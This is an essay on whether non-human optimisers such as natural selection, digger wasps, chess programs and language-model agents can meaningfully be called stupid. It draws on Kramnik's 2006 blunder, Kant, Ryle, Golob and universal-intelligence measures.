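# Stupidity in non-human optimisers: whether the concept is coherent, and what avoiding it would require

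## What "stupid" and "optimiser" mean

People ordinarily use "stupid" to criticise one another's acts and minds, but they also apply it to things that are not persons, such as an insect that repeats a useless routine, a chess program or chatbot that loses from a winning position, and even natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that leave more offspring spread through a population. These are all optimisers, which are processes that reliably produce outcomes ranking high by some ordering, whether or not they have minds. Psychologists and philosophers have studied what "stupid" means when one person says it of another. It is less clear what the word means when applied to an optimiser quite unlike a person, or what it would take to build a system that never deserved it.

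### One losing move

On 27 November 2006 the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, played Black against the program Deep Fritz in Bonn. At move 34 a king move would have led to a forced draw, but he moved his queen to e3 and Fritz checkmated him on the next move. ChessBase's *How could Kramnik overlook the mate?* (2006), a report by the firm that sells Fritz, gives his account from the press conference. He said he was not tired and had been calculating this line since move 29, rechecking it after every move, but then had "some kind of blackout".

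When a beginner plays the same move, calling it stupid means, if it means anything beyond rudeness, that the beginner cannot yet scan a board for threats. Someone who calls Kramnik's move stupid assumes he has that ability and is complaining that it failed.

Now suppose a program plays the same move. ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* reports that just before the blunder, Fritz was examining 9.462 million positions a second, and in 28 seconds had searched 18 half-moves deep and found the forced draw. A working program like this does not overlook a mate in one. If it put its queen on e3, we would look for a fault in the code, a wrongly entered position or a setting meant to make it play badly, and "stupid" would describe the fault or whoever chose the setting. The move and its result are the same in all three cases, but "stupid" means something different each time because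 it describes whatever produced the move.

### Four things the word covers

Everyday speakers seldom use the word for weak ability alone. Aczel, Palfi and Kekecs (2015), in *What is stupid?*, collected stories from websites and student diaries in which somebody called an act stupid, and asked Hungarian undergraduates to pick the causes. The stories fell into three groups:

- confident ignorance, 49% of stories (burglars who meant to steal phones took satellite-navigation devices, left them switched on, and so led the police to themselves);
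- absentmindedness or lack of practicality, 33% (someone put too much air in car tyres);
- lack of control, 18% (someone cancelled a meeting with a good friend to go on playing video games).

Low IQ was among the causes on offer, but it did not form a group of its own.

In the same study, only 0.5% of the answers that called an act stupid gave the actor no responsibility for it. This suggests that the everyday word presupposes a responsible actor, which bears on whether it can apply to wasps and programs. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students may rarely have had a blameless actor to judge. Even for the stories that the researchers had rewritten to remove responsibility, the median rating of responsibility was 6 out of 10.

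For analysis, it is more useful to divide cases by what went wrong. The beginner lacks an ability. The philosopher Sacha Golob, in *A New Theory of Stupidity*, calls this "dumbness", a lack of the processing power that IQ tests measure. Other authors use the word differently. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, as Aczel and colleagues summarise him, uses "smart" for processing power and "dumb" or "stupid" for poor rational control over it, so one person can be both smart and dumb. In *Some thoughts about artificial stupidity and artificial dumbness*, Lieber, Mailly and colleagues (2023) match "dumb" with the French *bête*, which describes someone who fails to draw an easy conclusion, while *stupide* describes someone who draws the wrong one. For Kant, whom Golob discusses, stupidity is an inborn lack of judgement that even very learned people can have, and the simpleton who grasps little is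 not stupid. Because usage varies so much, this report will use "incapacity" instead of "dumbness" for the lack of an ability that a task needs.

Stupidity can also mean failing to make the best use of an ability one has. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, who edited a collection of essays on why smart people do stupid things, observed that most of its contributors had this sense in mind. The novelist Robert Musil called it "failure of intelligence" and thought it more dangerous than a lack of intelligence. Lieber and colleagues usefully add that an agent is stupid only if it keeps making an error after its dealings with the world have given it good reasons to stop, since everyone gives a bad answer sometimes. They think machines are more prone to this than people, because many have few or no sensors and all of them can keep processing the same data in the same way without tiring.

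Imprudence, or foolishness, concerns risk and priorities. Golob borrows Stanovich's example of John Allen Paulos, a noted mathematician who could reason well about numbers but lost large sums in a series of increasingly ill-judged bets on the stock market.

Golob thinks a plain error, such as skimming an email and misreading the meeting place, need not be stupid in any sense. But the line between error and stupidity is hard to draw, as an example from Lieber and colleagues shows. The product of 12,345 and 67,890 is 838,102,050. An answer of −1 looks stupid. An answer of 838,102,051 will look like a slip to some people and stupid to others, because the product must end in 0, as 67,890 does. An answer of 838,012,050 will probably look less stupid than 838,102,051.

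They attribute the difference to "distance" from the right result, but the more forgivable answer is off by 90,000 and the less forgivable one by 1, so the distance cannot be arithmetical. The two mistakes differ in how much work it takes to catch them. A glance at the last digit exposes the error of 1, while catching the error of 90,000 requires doing the sum again. On this reading, a failure looks stupid to the degree that the means of avoiding it were available, and this can apply to a machine as well as to a person.

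Kramnik's move could belong under any of the four headings, and we cannot tell which from the moves alone. Alexander Roshal, a chess trainer and editor, told ChessBase that a queen mating on h7 with the support of a knight on f8 is so rare that even grandmasters do not have the pattern in memory. If he was right, Kramnik had a tiny local incapacity. A grandmaster commenting on the game also missed the mate, which supports Roshal's explanation. If Kramnik habitually rechecked his own plans and neglected his opponent's threats, he misused an ability. If he saw the draw, sensed some danger and gambled on a win anyway, he was imprudent. He described the move as a lapse that had never happened to him before, which fits plain error best.

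### Goal, environment, policy, value

A few more terms let us ask the same question about systems that make no public statements. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) provides a convenient setting for these terms. In it, language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, play full games of chess. At each turn the model can request the current board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It gets no record of earlier moves. It loses if it uses up ten exchanges without moving, or fails three times within one exchange to produce a valid action.

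The *goal* is the ordering, or the utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number), that someone uses to judge the system's outcomes. Here a win ranks above a draw and a draw above a loss. The system need not contain this goal or want anything.

The *environment* is whatever the system acts on and receives observations and rewards from. For the model, this includes the board, the opponent and the software that checks each move.

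A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the system does after any history of observations. "Always take the first move on the list" is a policy, and so is the function a trained model computes. A policy covers situations that never arise, so one can criticise it without waiting for it to fail.

The *value* of a situation is how well things will turn out from there, measured by the goal, if the players follow stated policies. Value is exact in chess, because with best play on both sides every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) defines a blunder as a move that makes this value worse for the player who moves. Kramnik blundered because his move turned a position that was at least a draw into a lost one. By this definition, a player whose position is already lost cannot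 blunder, however absurd the move.

For most positions, this value is impossible to compute in practice. Anderson and colleagues therefore kept to positions with at most six pieces, for which complete tables of results exist. Kolasani and colleagues wanted to grade whole games, so they used a chess engine's estimate of the winning chances and counted a drop of 30 percentage points or more as a blunder. A move that leaves a won position still won but much harder to win may be a blunder by the second method but not by the first.

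The word "reliably" matters in the definition of an optimiser because luck can also produce good outcomes. A player that picks legal moves at random will sometimes find a good one. Kolasani and colleagues tested models against such a player. The 15 models specially trained for step-by-step reasoning won 45.4% of their games on average, and the 29 without that training won 0.7%. Measured by wins, most of those 29 hardly counted as optimisers in that setting, though they may have done better at other tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results do not describe current ones.

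### Four cases

**Natural selection** is the case least like a person. Its usual ordering is reproductive success, and it produces bodies and behaviour that rank high by that ordering without anyone planning them. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on a termite mound that closely resembles Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona: "There is no Gaudí in the termite castle". The vocabulary of the previous paragraphs fits selection only loosely, because selection has no sensors and its "policy" is just the regular way a population's make-up responds to its surroundings.

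In a famous anecdote, a female **digger wasp** (*Sphex*) brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she fetches it back to the entrance and inspects again. In the popular version, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the tale from Hofstadter and Dennett back through a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879.

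Fabre reported forty repetitions, but he also reported that wasps in another colony of the same species seized the cricket and dragged it straight in after two or three rounds. Wooldridge left out a similar result from American observers, which his probable source mentions. Recent fieldwork casts further doubt on the idea that digger wasps are stupid. Jeremy Field of the University of Exeter and colleagues found that a kind of digger wasp that hunts caterpillars can keep track of up to nine nests at once and feed its young in order of age. Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling* reports that only 1.5% of 1,293 deliveries went to the wrong nest.

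**The chess program**, for which Deep Fritz can stand, has an undisputed goal and an ability far above any human's, in one narrow environment.

A **language-model agent** is a language model whose output triggers actions, such as the moves in Kolasani and colleagues' games. Its environment can be almost anything with a text interface, and people may judge the same agent by many different goals.

### The parts of the verdict

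All four cases raise the questions of whether "stupid" has a definite meaning when applied to a wasp, a program or a process without a mind and, if it does, what a guarantee against stupidity would have to contain. A natural name for such a guarantee is a "dumbness-avoidance property". The phrase appears to have no established definition, so its content has to come from existing formal guarantees for learning and decision-making systems. As a working definition, it is a guarantee that a system's avoidable failures stay within a stated limit, where an avoidable failure means doing worse by a stated goal than the available information and resources allowed.

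A judgement such as "The wasp is stupid" depends heavily on details that speakers usually leave out: the system being judged, the scale, the goal, the resources and circumstances, and the cause. The discussion covers them in that order.

The system might be the individual wasp, her inherited routine, or the natural selection that shaped the routine. The scale might be one trip to the burrow, forty trips, or a lifetime of feeding young. If the goal is to get this cricket underground quickly, the fortieth inspection is a waste, but if the goal is to raise healthy offspring, inspecting the burrow before every delivery may well be worth the time.

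A small nervous system limits which policies are possible, and the theory of bounded optimality accounts for such limits by comparing a program only with others that the same machine could run. The wasp's circumstances were also unusual, since crickets do not normally jump backwards each time a wasp turns away. Fabre himself concluded that instincts are perfectly adapted to natural conditions and helpless against artificial ones. People's mistakes also depend heavily on circumstances. When Anderson and colleagues compared the player's skill, the time left and the difficulty of the position as predictors of chess blunders, difficulty was by far the strongest.

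The cause comes last because the same result can have different causes. The language models without reasoning training almost never beat a random opponent at chess, but the opponent checkmated them in only 2.8% of games. In 71.9% of games, they lost because they failed to give a valid action within the rules of the exchange, and better chess strategy alone would not have prevented those losses.

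## Whether something that is not a person can be stupid

Nobody calls a stone stupid, although it knows nothing, learns nothing and cannot follow a rule. We seem to call something stupid only when it has some relevant ability and that ability has gone wrong in some way. Philosophers who write about stupidity disagree about which ability this is, and much of the argument over whether wasps and programs can be stupid comes from that disagreement.

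### Having rules and applying them

Kant's account, as Golob sets it out, rests on two faculties. The understanding supplies concepts, which are packages of rules for inference, such as "if x is a body, then x is extended". Judgement is the ability to tell whether a particular thing falls under a rule, and stupidity is the lack of it. Kant's examples are a physician, a judge and a statesman who know many fine rules but cannot match them to a particular patient, case or crisis. He thought teaching could not help such people, because a teacher could only offer another rule for applying the first, and they would need judgement to apply that rule too.

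Kant defines stupidity as a lack of judgement, which, taken literally, would make a stone stupid. His examples suggest that a stupid thing must at least have rules to misapply, so a wasp or a program would need concepts before it could be stupid.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* to attack the belief that an act is intelligent because a hidden act of thinking precedes and steers it. People can also think well or badly, so the hidden thinking would need earlier intelligent thinking to steer it, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that what separates sensible from silly operations is "not their parentage but their procedure". A clown who trips on purpose may move just as a clumsy man does, but the clown's fall is skilful because he has rehearsed it, times it well and does it where the children can see. It doesn't also need a second performance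 inside his head to be skilful.

For Ryle, stupidity lies in how someone does things, so it differs from ignorance, and a well-informed person can be silly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* quotes him comparing thinking with fencing and skating, which people do with more or less skill, and hence more or less stupidly.

Ryle does not require a hidden mental event that a machine could lack, but he does require more than good performance. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet we call neither intelligent. We save that word for the people responsible for their performances. The clock and the seal only satisfy criteria, while an intelligent agent applies them, in that it is ready to notice and correct its lapses, improve on its successes and learn from the example of others. By the same reasoning,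 a clock that runs slow is not stupid, because we can fault something for careless work only if it could have taken care.

### A classifier that could not answer "none of these"

The literary scholar Michael Falk thinks AI systems meet Kant's description of stupidity. In *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), he distinguishes "stupidity of understanding", lacking the concepts a situation calls for, from "stupidity of judgement", having the concepts but misapplying them. He attributes both to Kant. Kant did not count the first as stupidity, but Falk's case against AI depends only on the second.

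Falk's example is GoogLeNet, a program that won the 2014 ImageNet contest for recognising what is in photographs. Its five best guesses included the right label for 93.33% of 150,000 images it had never processed. It has about 5,000 filters, which detect features such as an edge or a dog's nose, and it sorts images into 1,000 categories. Falk adds these together and credits it with roughly 6,000 concepts and a capable understanding. Yet people can fool powerful networks of this type by pasting one picture into another, rotating an object or imperceptibly altering a few pixels. The network then confidently gives an absurd label. Falk argues that no amount of training data can teach it when to use the concepts it has.

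The count of concepts is doubtful, because having a concept in Kant's sense involves being able to draw inferences from it. Someone who has the concept *koala* can infer that the thing in the picture is alive and was once smaller. GoogLeNet produced the label but could infer nothing from it. A filter that responds to dogs' noses satisfies a criterion without applying it, much like the trained circus seal in Ryle's example.

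Falk's own distinction also creates a problem for his argument. He writes that, as far as GoogLeNet is concerned, there are only 1,000 things in the universe. But a system with 1,000 labels and no label for "none of these" is missing a category. By his definitions that is stupidity of understanding, the kind he thinks learning can remedy. Engineers can try to remedy it by adding such a label or training the system to abstain.

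Despite these objections, we can still usefully describe GoogLeNet's failure without referring to concepts. GoogLeNet did well on pictures like those in its training set and had no means of detecting when a picture was unlike them. Falk extends his verdict to the smartest AI of 2020. His example cannot show how current models fare, since many of them describe pictures in sentences and have no fixed list of labels.

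### Golob's two conditions

Golob reverses Kant's account. Kant's stupid physician has the right concept and cannot get from it to the patient. Golob's stupid agent faces the particular case and cannot get from it to the concept it calls for. On his definition, an individual or group is stupid with respect to a goal and a concept if and only if:

1. using the concept in pursuit of the goal is self-hampering, meaning that it undermines the agent's own ability to reach the goal; and
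2. the agent uses it because it has no better concept that could do the same explanatory work, or has one but can reach it only with difficulty.

Golob's main example is Douglas Haig, who commanded the British forces on the Western Front from December 1915. General Sir Ian Hamilton supposedly remarked that Haig thought of trench warfare as "mobile operations at the halt". Golob asks what would follow if this were fair, without taking a position on whether it was.

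Haig had trained in cavalry warfare and, on this version of events, used its concepts to make sense of a static front. He badly wanted a successful command, and these concepts made one harder to achieve, so the first condition holds. The second holds if he used them because he had no other framework that could explain what was happening. If he instead understood trench warfare but kept to the old ideas because they left him more free time, he was negligent. The difference matters for the remedy, because replacing an idle general with an energetic one could fix negligence, but a new general with the same training would probably bring the same concepts.

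Parts of this account fit things that are not persons. Golob says that groups can be stupid, and he traces stupidity mainly to traditions such as the army's system of officer training. He also links stupidity less closely to blame. Aristotle's physics used concepts that now look inadequate, and one of Golob's options is to call him stupid but not blame him, since nobody in his time could have been expected to do better.

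The other parts are harder to meet. The agent needs concepts and a goal of its own, because Golob assumes that we describe goals in terms under which the agent would value them. Village elders who can explain illness only by witchcraft are stupid if they want less illness. If they instead want to stop people questioning their leadership, the same concept serves them well, and an outsider's concern about illness does not make them stupid. Similarly, Deep Fritz can fail by our ordering "win, draw, loss", but it hampers itself only if winning is in some sense its own aim.

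### Errors that persist

Lieber and colleagues propose a criterion for stupidity that does not require concepts, namely persistence in error despite good reasons to stop. They treat stupid answers separately, and think an answer can be stupid only if it departs from some suitable way of reasoning. Their example comes from Ionesco's play *Rhinoceros*: cats are mortal, Socrates is mortal, therefore Socrates is a cat. The premises are true, and we can point to the bad step. Answering a multiplication problem with "Stéphanie de Monaco" is absurd rather than stupid, because no calculation leads anywhere near that answer.

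The distinction between *bête* and *stupide* applies well to machines. Suppose a chess server rejects a program's illegal move with a message explaining why. A program that learns nothing from the message is *bête*, while one that concludes from it that the server is broken is *stupide*.

Lieber and colleagues' view that a lack of sensors makes machines more prone to stupidity fits badly with their own criterion. A pocket calculator with a faulty chip will keep giving wrong answers, but it doesn't meet the criterion because nothing has given it a reason to stop. A person who notices the errors and keeps using it is a better candidate for stupidity. Lieber and colleagues also remark that a calculator is no more aware of numbers than a clock is of the time, and that the intelligence such programs show comes more from their designers. By the same reasoning, much of the stupidity in these programs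 comes from their designers too.

Persistence in error counts against a machine only if the machine can receive correction and change in response. A language-model agent can do both within a single conversation. If a model in Kolasani and colleagues' chess games sends the same illegal move three times, despite receiving an explanation of the error after each of the first two, it has persisted in error in this sense. We can establish that from the record of the game without deciding whether the model has concepts.

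### The wasp as evidence

The best-known example of persistence in an animal is the digger wasp that inspects her burrow again each time an experimenter moves her cricket. Hofstadter quoted the story in *Scientific American* in 1982 and contrasted the wasp's routine with our sense of ourselves as conscious beings. Dennett referred to it in works published between 1973 and 2003. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he used it to express a fear about free will, that people too may be "sphexish", only less obviously.

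The story is persuasive because it has two stages. At first the wasp seems to be checking that all is well before she brings the food in. Then the experimenter's trick makes it look as though each step merely triggers the next, and she no longer seems sensible. Wooldridge, whose version they quoted, compared her behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer's memory, which made sense to readers who knew about computers but little about insects.

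Keijzer reviewed a century of fieldwork on the experiment and found that the second stage often fails. George and Elizabeth Peckham, the American observers whose result Wooldridge left out, tested one wasp on several days. She repeated the routine four times on one day, four on another and seven on the last, and each day she then dragged her grasshopper straight in. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends observed up to twenty repetitions in a related species that hunts caterpillars. Walter Teschner confirmed that maximum in 1959 but found that another species in the same genus stopped after three or four.

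The most careful test Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions, one after another. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the loop and pulled the prey in from one of the new positions, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out. Long repetition is therefore fairly common in this species but far from universal, and a test that stops at fifteen repetitions cannot show that any wasp would go on for ever.

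The repetition may also not be a mistake. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they come out facing the prey, and for them the visit is part of getting the prey in. Brockmann thought that going back in and repositioning the prey was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck. Teschner watched wasps that nest on sandy slopes, where caterpillars slide away without an experimenter moving them. One wasp lost her caterpillar six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, braked it with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

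The story is therefore not proof that insects in general are rigid automata, though none of this proves that wasps understand what burrows are for. Under the persistence criterion, we would have to judge wasps individually, and even Brockmann's twelve count as stupid only if their fifteenth inspection was an error.

Keijzer offers two hypotheses for why the story survived the evidence against it. One is that it suits both people who think the human mind is a mechanism and people who think it isn't. The other is that people may judge quickly and automatically whether something is an agent, and an animal that an experimenter can control completely may stop looking like one. He also cites two philosophers who persisted in using the wasp as an illustration in 2007, despite conceding in a footnote that the example might not work.

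### The case for keeping the word for humans

The French noun *bête* means "beast", so calling someone *bête* compares them with an animal. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze argued in *Difference and Repetition* (1968) that animals are in fact protected from *bêtise* (stupidity) by the form they have as members of a species, and that human thought has no such protection. Golob quotes Deleuze's description of stupidity as an "inability to constitute, comprehend or determine a problem as such". On this account, stupidity is a failure to grasp what the problem is, and a wrong answer is minor by comparison. Only a being that has to work out its own problems can fail in this way.

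*Deleuze's Bêtise* (2016) reads Deleuze as removing humans from their traditional place at the top of the ladder of nature, because what distinguishes them is a kind of bestiality.

In *The Beast and the Sovereign*, his seminars from 2001 to 2003, Jacques Derrida objected that Deleuze had kept the old boundary between "man" and "the animal", which treats humans as free and animals as capable only of fixed reactions. He also doubted that humans have the free and responsible self that this boundary assumes. *Doing and Saying Stupid Things in the Twentieth Century* (2013) defends Deleuze, arguing that Derrida missed the basis of Deleuze's account in the philosopher Gilbert Simondon's work on individuation, the process by which an individual takes shape. The defence depends on distinguishing the individuation that belongs to a species from the individuation of a psyche.

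Even if that defence is right about Deleuze, we still need an explanation of which creatures undergo psychic individuation and why the others do not. The wasp studies partly support Derrida. Wasps of one species behaved differently in different colonies, and the wasp on the slope apparently found a new method, so members of a species can vary more than the popular story suggests. Deleuze could answer that varying a method is different from working out what the problem is.

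His argument is less informative about machines. A language model belongs to no species, so it has no inherited form to protect it from stupidity. To argue that it cannot be stupid, a follower of Deleuze would need the further premise that programs only receive problems and never form them. This is plausible for Deep Fritz, which gets its problem from the rules of chess, but harder to defend for an agent that has to decide which tasks would satisfy a vague request.

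### Is it a category mistake?

A blunter objection is that "stupid wasp" and "stupid program" make no sense, so it is pointless to ask whether they are true. Ryle called this type of error a category mistake, which is treating something as belonging to one logical type when it belongs to another. In his example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. He has already seen it, because the University is the way those things are organised.

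The objection works well against "natural selection is stupid", if "stupid" has Ryle's sense. Selection is related to the lives and deaths of organisms roughly as the University is related to its colleges. Once we have described which organisms left more offspring and which heritable traits made the difference, there is nothing else that could have paid more attention. Ryle also discusses the Average Taxpayer, whom nobody can meet. We can say that the average taxpayer's income is low without supposing that some particular person is underpaid. Similarly, we can judge the products of selection by an ordering, or complain that evolution is inefficient, without supposing that anyone was careless.

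The objection is much weaker when applied to wasps and programs. A wasp or a running program is a particular thing that acts at particular times. Ryle's marks of intelligent performance are also largely visible in behaviour, because we can watch whether something detects and corrects a lapse. Ten of Brockmann's wasps changed what they did, and the others either did not or never finished the test. Since we can check a claim of stupidity in this way, the claim makes sense, though it may be false or unfair.

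### What the tests require

The table applies each requirement to the four cases. Its last row gives the working definition of avoidable failure, which is less demanding than any of the philosophers' accounts.

| What has to be true | Natural selection | Digger wasp | Deep Fritz | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has concepts or rules and misapplies them | No | No clear evidence of concepts | Not in normal play | Possible, if it has concepts |
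| It can correct its own lapses but performs badly | Category mistake | Possible for wasps that can change method | Doubtful, since it rejects bad moves by a fixed procedure | Possible |
| It hampers its own goal for want of a better concept | No | No clear evidence | No | Only if it has concepts and goals of its own |
| It persists in error despite corrective feedback | No agent receives the feedback | Some wasps, if the repetition is an error | Only if feedback reaches it and it can change | Yes, if it repeats a move after an explained rejection |
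| It has to form its own problems and fails to | No | Not for Deleuze | No | Disputed |
| It does worse by a stated goal than its information and resources allowed | Hard to say what was available | Possible | Possible | Possible |

For Kant, Falk and Golob, only something that has concepts can be stupid. We cannot say firmly whether a language model meets that requirement until we know what counts as having a concept, and watching the model lose at chess will not settle that. Ryle, and Lieber and colleagues, require a capacity for self-correction, which is easier to test because we can supply the correction and see how the model responds.

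Responsibility matters less here than in the everyday usage that Aczel and colleagues recorded. Golob allows blameless stupidity, and Lieber and colleagues do not mention blame in their criterion. Someone who thinks "stupid" always implies blame should not call a wasp stupid, but can still accept everything in the table about how the wasp behaves.

Something can fail avoidably without having concepts, learning or being responsible for what it does. There only has to be a goal that it could have served better. This makes avoidable failure the easiest of these notions to base a guarantee on, but it also covers things that hardly anyone would call stupid. A heating timer set twelve hours wrong warms an empty house and lets it go cold before the family comes home. The failure was avoidable because a different setting would have done better, but the family would call whoever set the timer stupid,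 rather than the timer itself.

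## Whether stupidity is the opposite of intelligence

The simplest account of stupidity is that it is low intelligence. On this account, intelligence varies by degree, as height does, and calling a wasp or a program stupid places it near the bottom of the scale. If this is right, avoiding stupidity just means being more intelligent, and we don't need a separate concept of avoidable failure.

### A scale for any agent

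To test this account we need a scale that covers wasps and programs as well as people. IQ will not do, because it only compares a person with other people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure for any system that exchanges information with its surroundings. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, the score Υ (upsilon) of an agent π is

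Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where:

- π is the agent's policy, which may leave some choices to chance;
- μ is an environment, which also supplies the goal, since its rewards define success;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is never negative and never more than 1;
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference machine;
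- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one for less than a millionth;
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all environments of this kind that a computer could simulate.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter count 10 as the intelligent answer, and they weight environments so that agents that favour simple hypotheses do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and decision-making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

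Averaging over environments matters because a stupid choice sometimes succeeds by luck, and such luck adds little to a score that covers every environment. In a game that Legg and Hutter invented, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. Any sensible player has learnt to say yes by the thirteenth note, but the questioner then shoots anyone who does. A player too stupid to have spotted the pattern may say no and live.

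The formula gives low scores to very different systems. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no patterns. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue plays chess extremely well, but it also scores very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and takes that action 90% of the time. The ranking is reasonable as a measure of generality, but it gives us no reason to call Deep Blue's chess stupid, since the crude learner is much worse at winning chess games.

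### Being wrong can take ability

Stupidity can't simply be a low score, because the system with the lowest score may not have the least ability. Suppose a program sorts photographs into two equally common kinds and is right only 5% of the time. Reversing its answers would make them right 95% of the time, so the program must be responding to a difference between the two kinds. A program that guesses would be right about half the time, whether or not its answers were reversed.

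Lieber and colleagues reached this result while considering how someone might build a stupid machine on purpose. They imagine training a classifier on photographs of naked mole rats and bicycles with the labels swapped. If the training works, the classifier will usually call mole rats bicycles and bicycles mole rats, and a user who knows this can usually get the right label by reversing its answer. A user can discover the pattern with only a few tests, because a classifier that guessed at random would get ten photographs in a row wrong only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

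Low accuracy is evidence of ability only if the two kinds of photograph are about equally common. If 95 of 100 photographs show bicycles and the other five show mole rats, a program that always answers "mole rat" is right 5% of the time. Reversing its answers would make it right 95% of the time, even though it doesn't distinguish between the two.

A wrong answer is less useful when there are more labels. With ten equally likely labels, ruling one out raises the chance of a correct guess only from 1/10 to 1/9. But the errors may still follow a rule. If a program reads every handwritten digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0, it is never right, but a user can recover the correct digits by subtracting one from each answer and changing 0 to 9. More generally, Lieber and colleagues state that a user can undo the error if each right answer corresponds to exactly one wrong answer. If the training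 examples instead pair each question with a random answer, the system learns only to imitate the random generator.

Their fifth author, the comedian François Rollin, had suggested in a book that artificial stupidity would be easy to build because it need only give wrong answers. Asked for the number of stars in the universe to the nearest 20%, such a system might say 8. His co-authors reply that training on wrong answers may produce either a competent system with its answers reversed or a source of nonsense, and that neither convincingly imitates a stupid person. A convincing imitation would have to show how it reached its false conclusions.

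### Negative intelligence

Scores in Legg and Hutter's original formula cannot be negative, because rewards cannot be negative. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can also punish an agent. An agent then has negative intelligence if its weighted average reward is below zero.

They define the *dual* of an agent as one that acts as the original would if every reward in its history had the opposite sign. Each environment has a dual too, which pays −r wherever the original pays r. Suppose we put the dual agent in some environment. It responds to each punishment as the original would respond to a reward, so its total is exactly the negative of what the original would collect in the dual environment. If every environment has the same complexity as its dual, the two have equal weights, and adding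 up over all environments gives

Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π)

The equal weights depend on the reference machine. Alexander and Hutter construct a suitable one by requiring every program to begin with a keyword that determines whether the rewards are reversed.

It follows that if some agent has the highest possible score, its dual has the lowest. The dual can run the same program with one extra step that flips the signs, so the lowest-scoring agent is as skilled as the highest-scoring one.

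The same result implies that any agent that ignores rewards scores zero. Flipping the signs of the rewards doesn't change its behaviour, so it is its own dual, and its score must equal its own negative. This applies to both the random agent and the inert agent, which repeats a single action forever. They score the same overall but fail in different environments. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that rewards an agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. An inert agent receives nothing there, while an agent that picks between two actions at random receives about half of the available reward. If the environment rewarded repetition instead, the inert agent would receive all of the available reward and the random agent would still receive about half.

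Whether a negative score shows stupidity depends on what we are judging. Getting every question wrong in a true-false test is as hard as getting every question right, and Alexander and Hutter suggest that we might assume a person who does so meant to. They quote a similar thought from Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, where Socrates says that an ignorant person who tries to lie will often tell the truth by accident, and only someone who knows the truth can lie every time. They therefore offer two measures without favouring either. The signed score measures performance, and its absolute value measures the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme.

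Even the absolute value of an agent's score can fail to reflect its ability. Alexander and Hutter also consider an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each run and then acts throughout as either a given agent or its dual. If the given agent is highly capable, the coin-tossing agent is just as capable in every run, but its gains and losses cancel, so it scores zero, like the inert agent.

A user who knew that an agent's score was negative could benefit from the agent by flipping its rewards. With photographs, a few tests are enough to find this out, but tests of an agent would have to cover every environment. Alexander and Hutter show that, for some reference machines with equal weights, no program can work out the sign of every agent's score. They leave open whether a program could do so for any other such machines.

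### Stupidity that needs intelligence

People do not seem to use "stupid" to mean the low end of a scale of intelligence. In Aczel and colleagues' study, low IQ did not form a separate group, and all three groups that emerged can include people with high IQs. This is evidence of how people use the word, not of how often intelligent people do stupid things.

Musil's contrast between a lack of intelligence and a failure of intelligence explains the pattern. Only a lack is the opposite of intelligence, because a failure requires some intelligence that could have worked. Stanovich's distinction between processing power and rational control similarly implies that a higher score on a test of mathematical ability might not have prevented Paulos's losses.

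Lieber and colleagues mention a definition of stupidity that doesn't depend on ability. The economic historian Carlo Cipolla called people stupid if they harm others while gaining nothing or harming themselves too. By this definition a very capable person could be extremely stupid, because capable people can do more damage.

Recent experiments have found something like a failure of intelligence in machines. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten language models tests that psychologists designed for people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player matches cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. When the weaker models worked from images, most of their errors came after they had found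 the right rule. The models either drifted away from it or went back to one that the feedback had ruled out.

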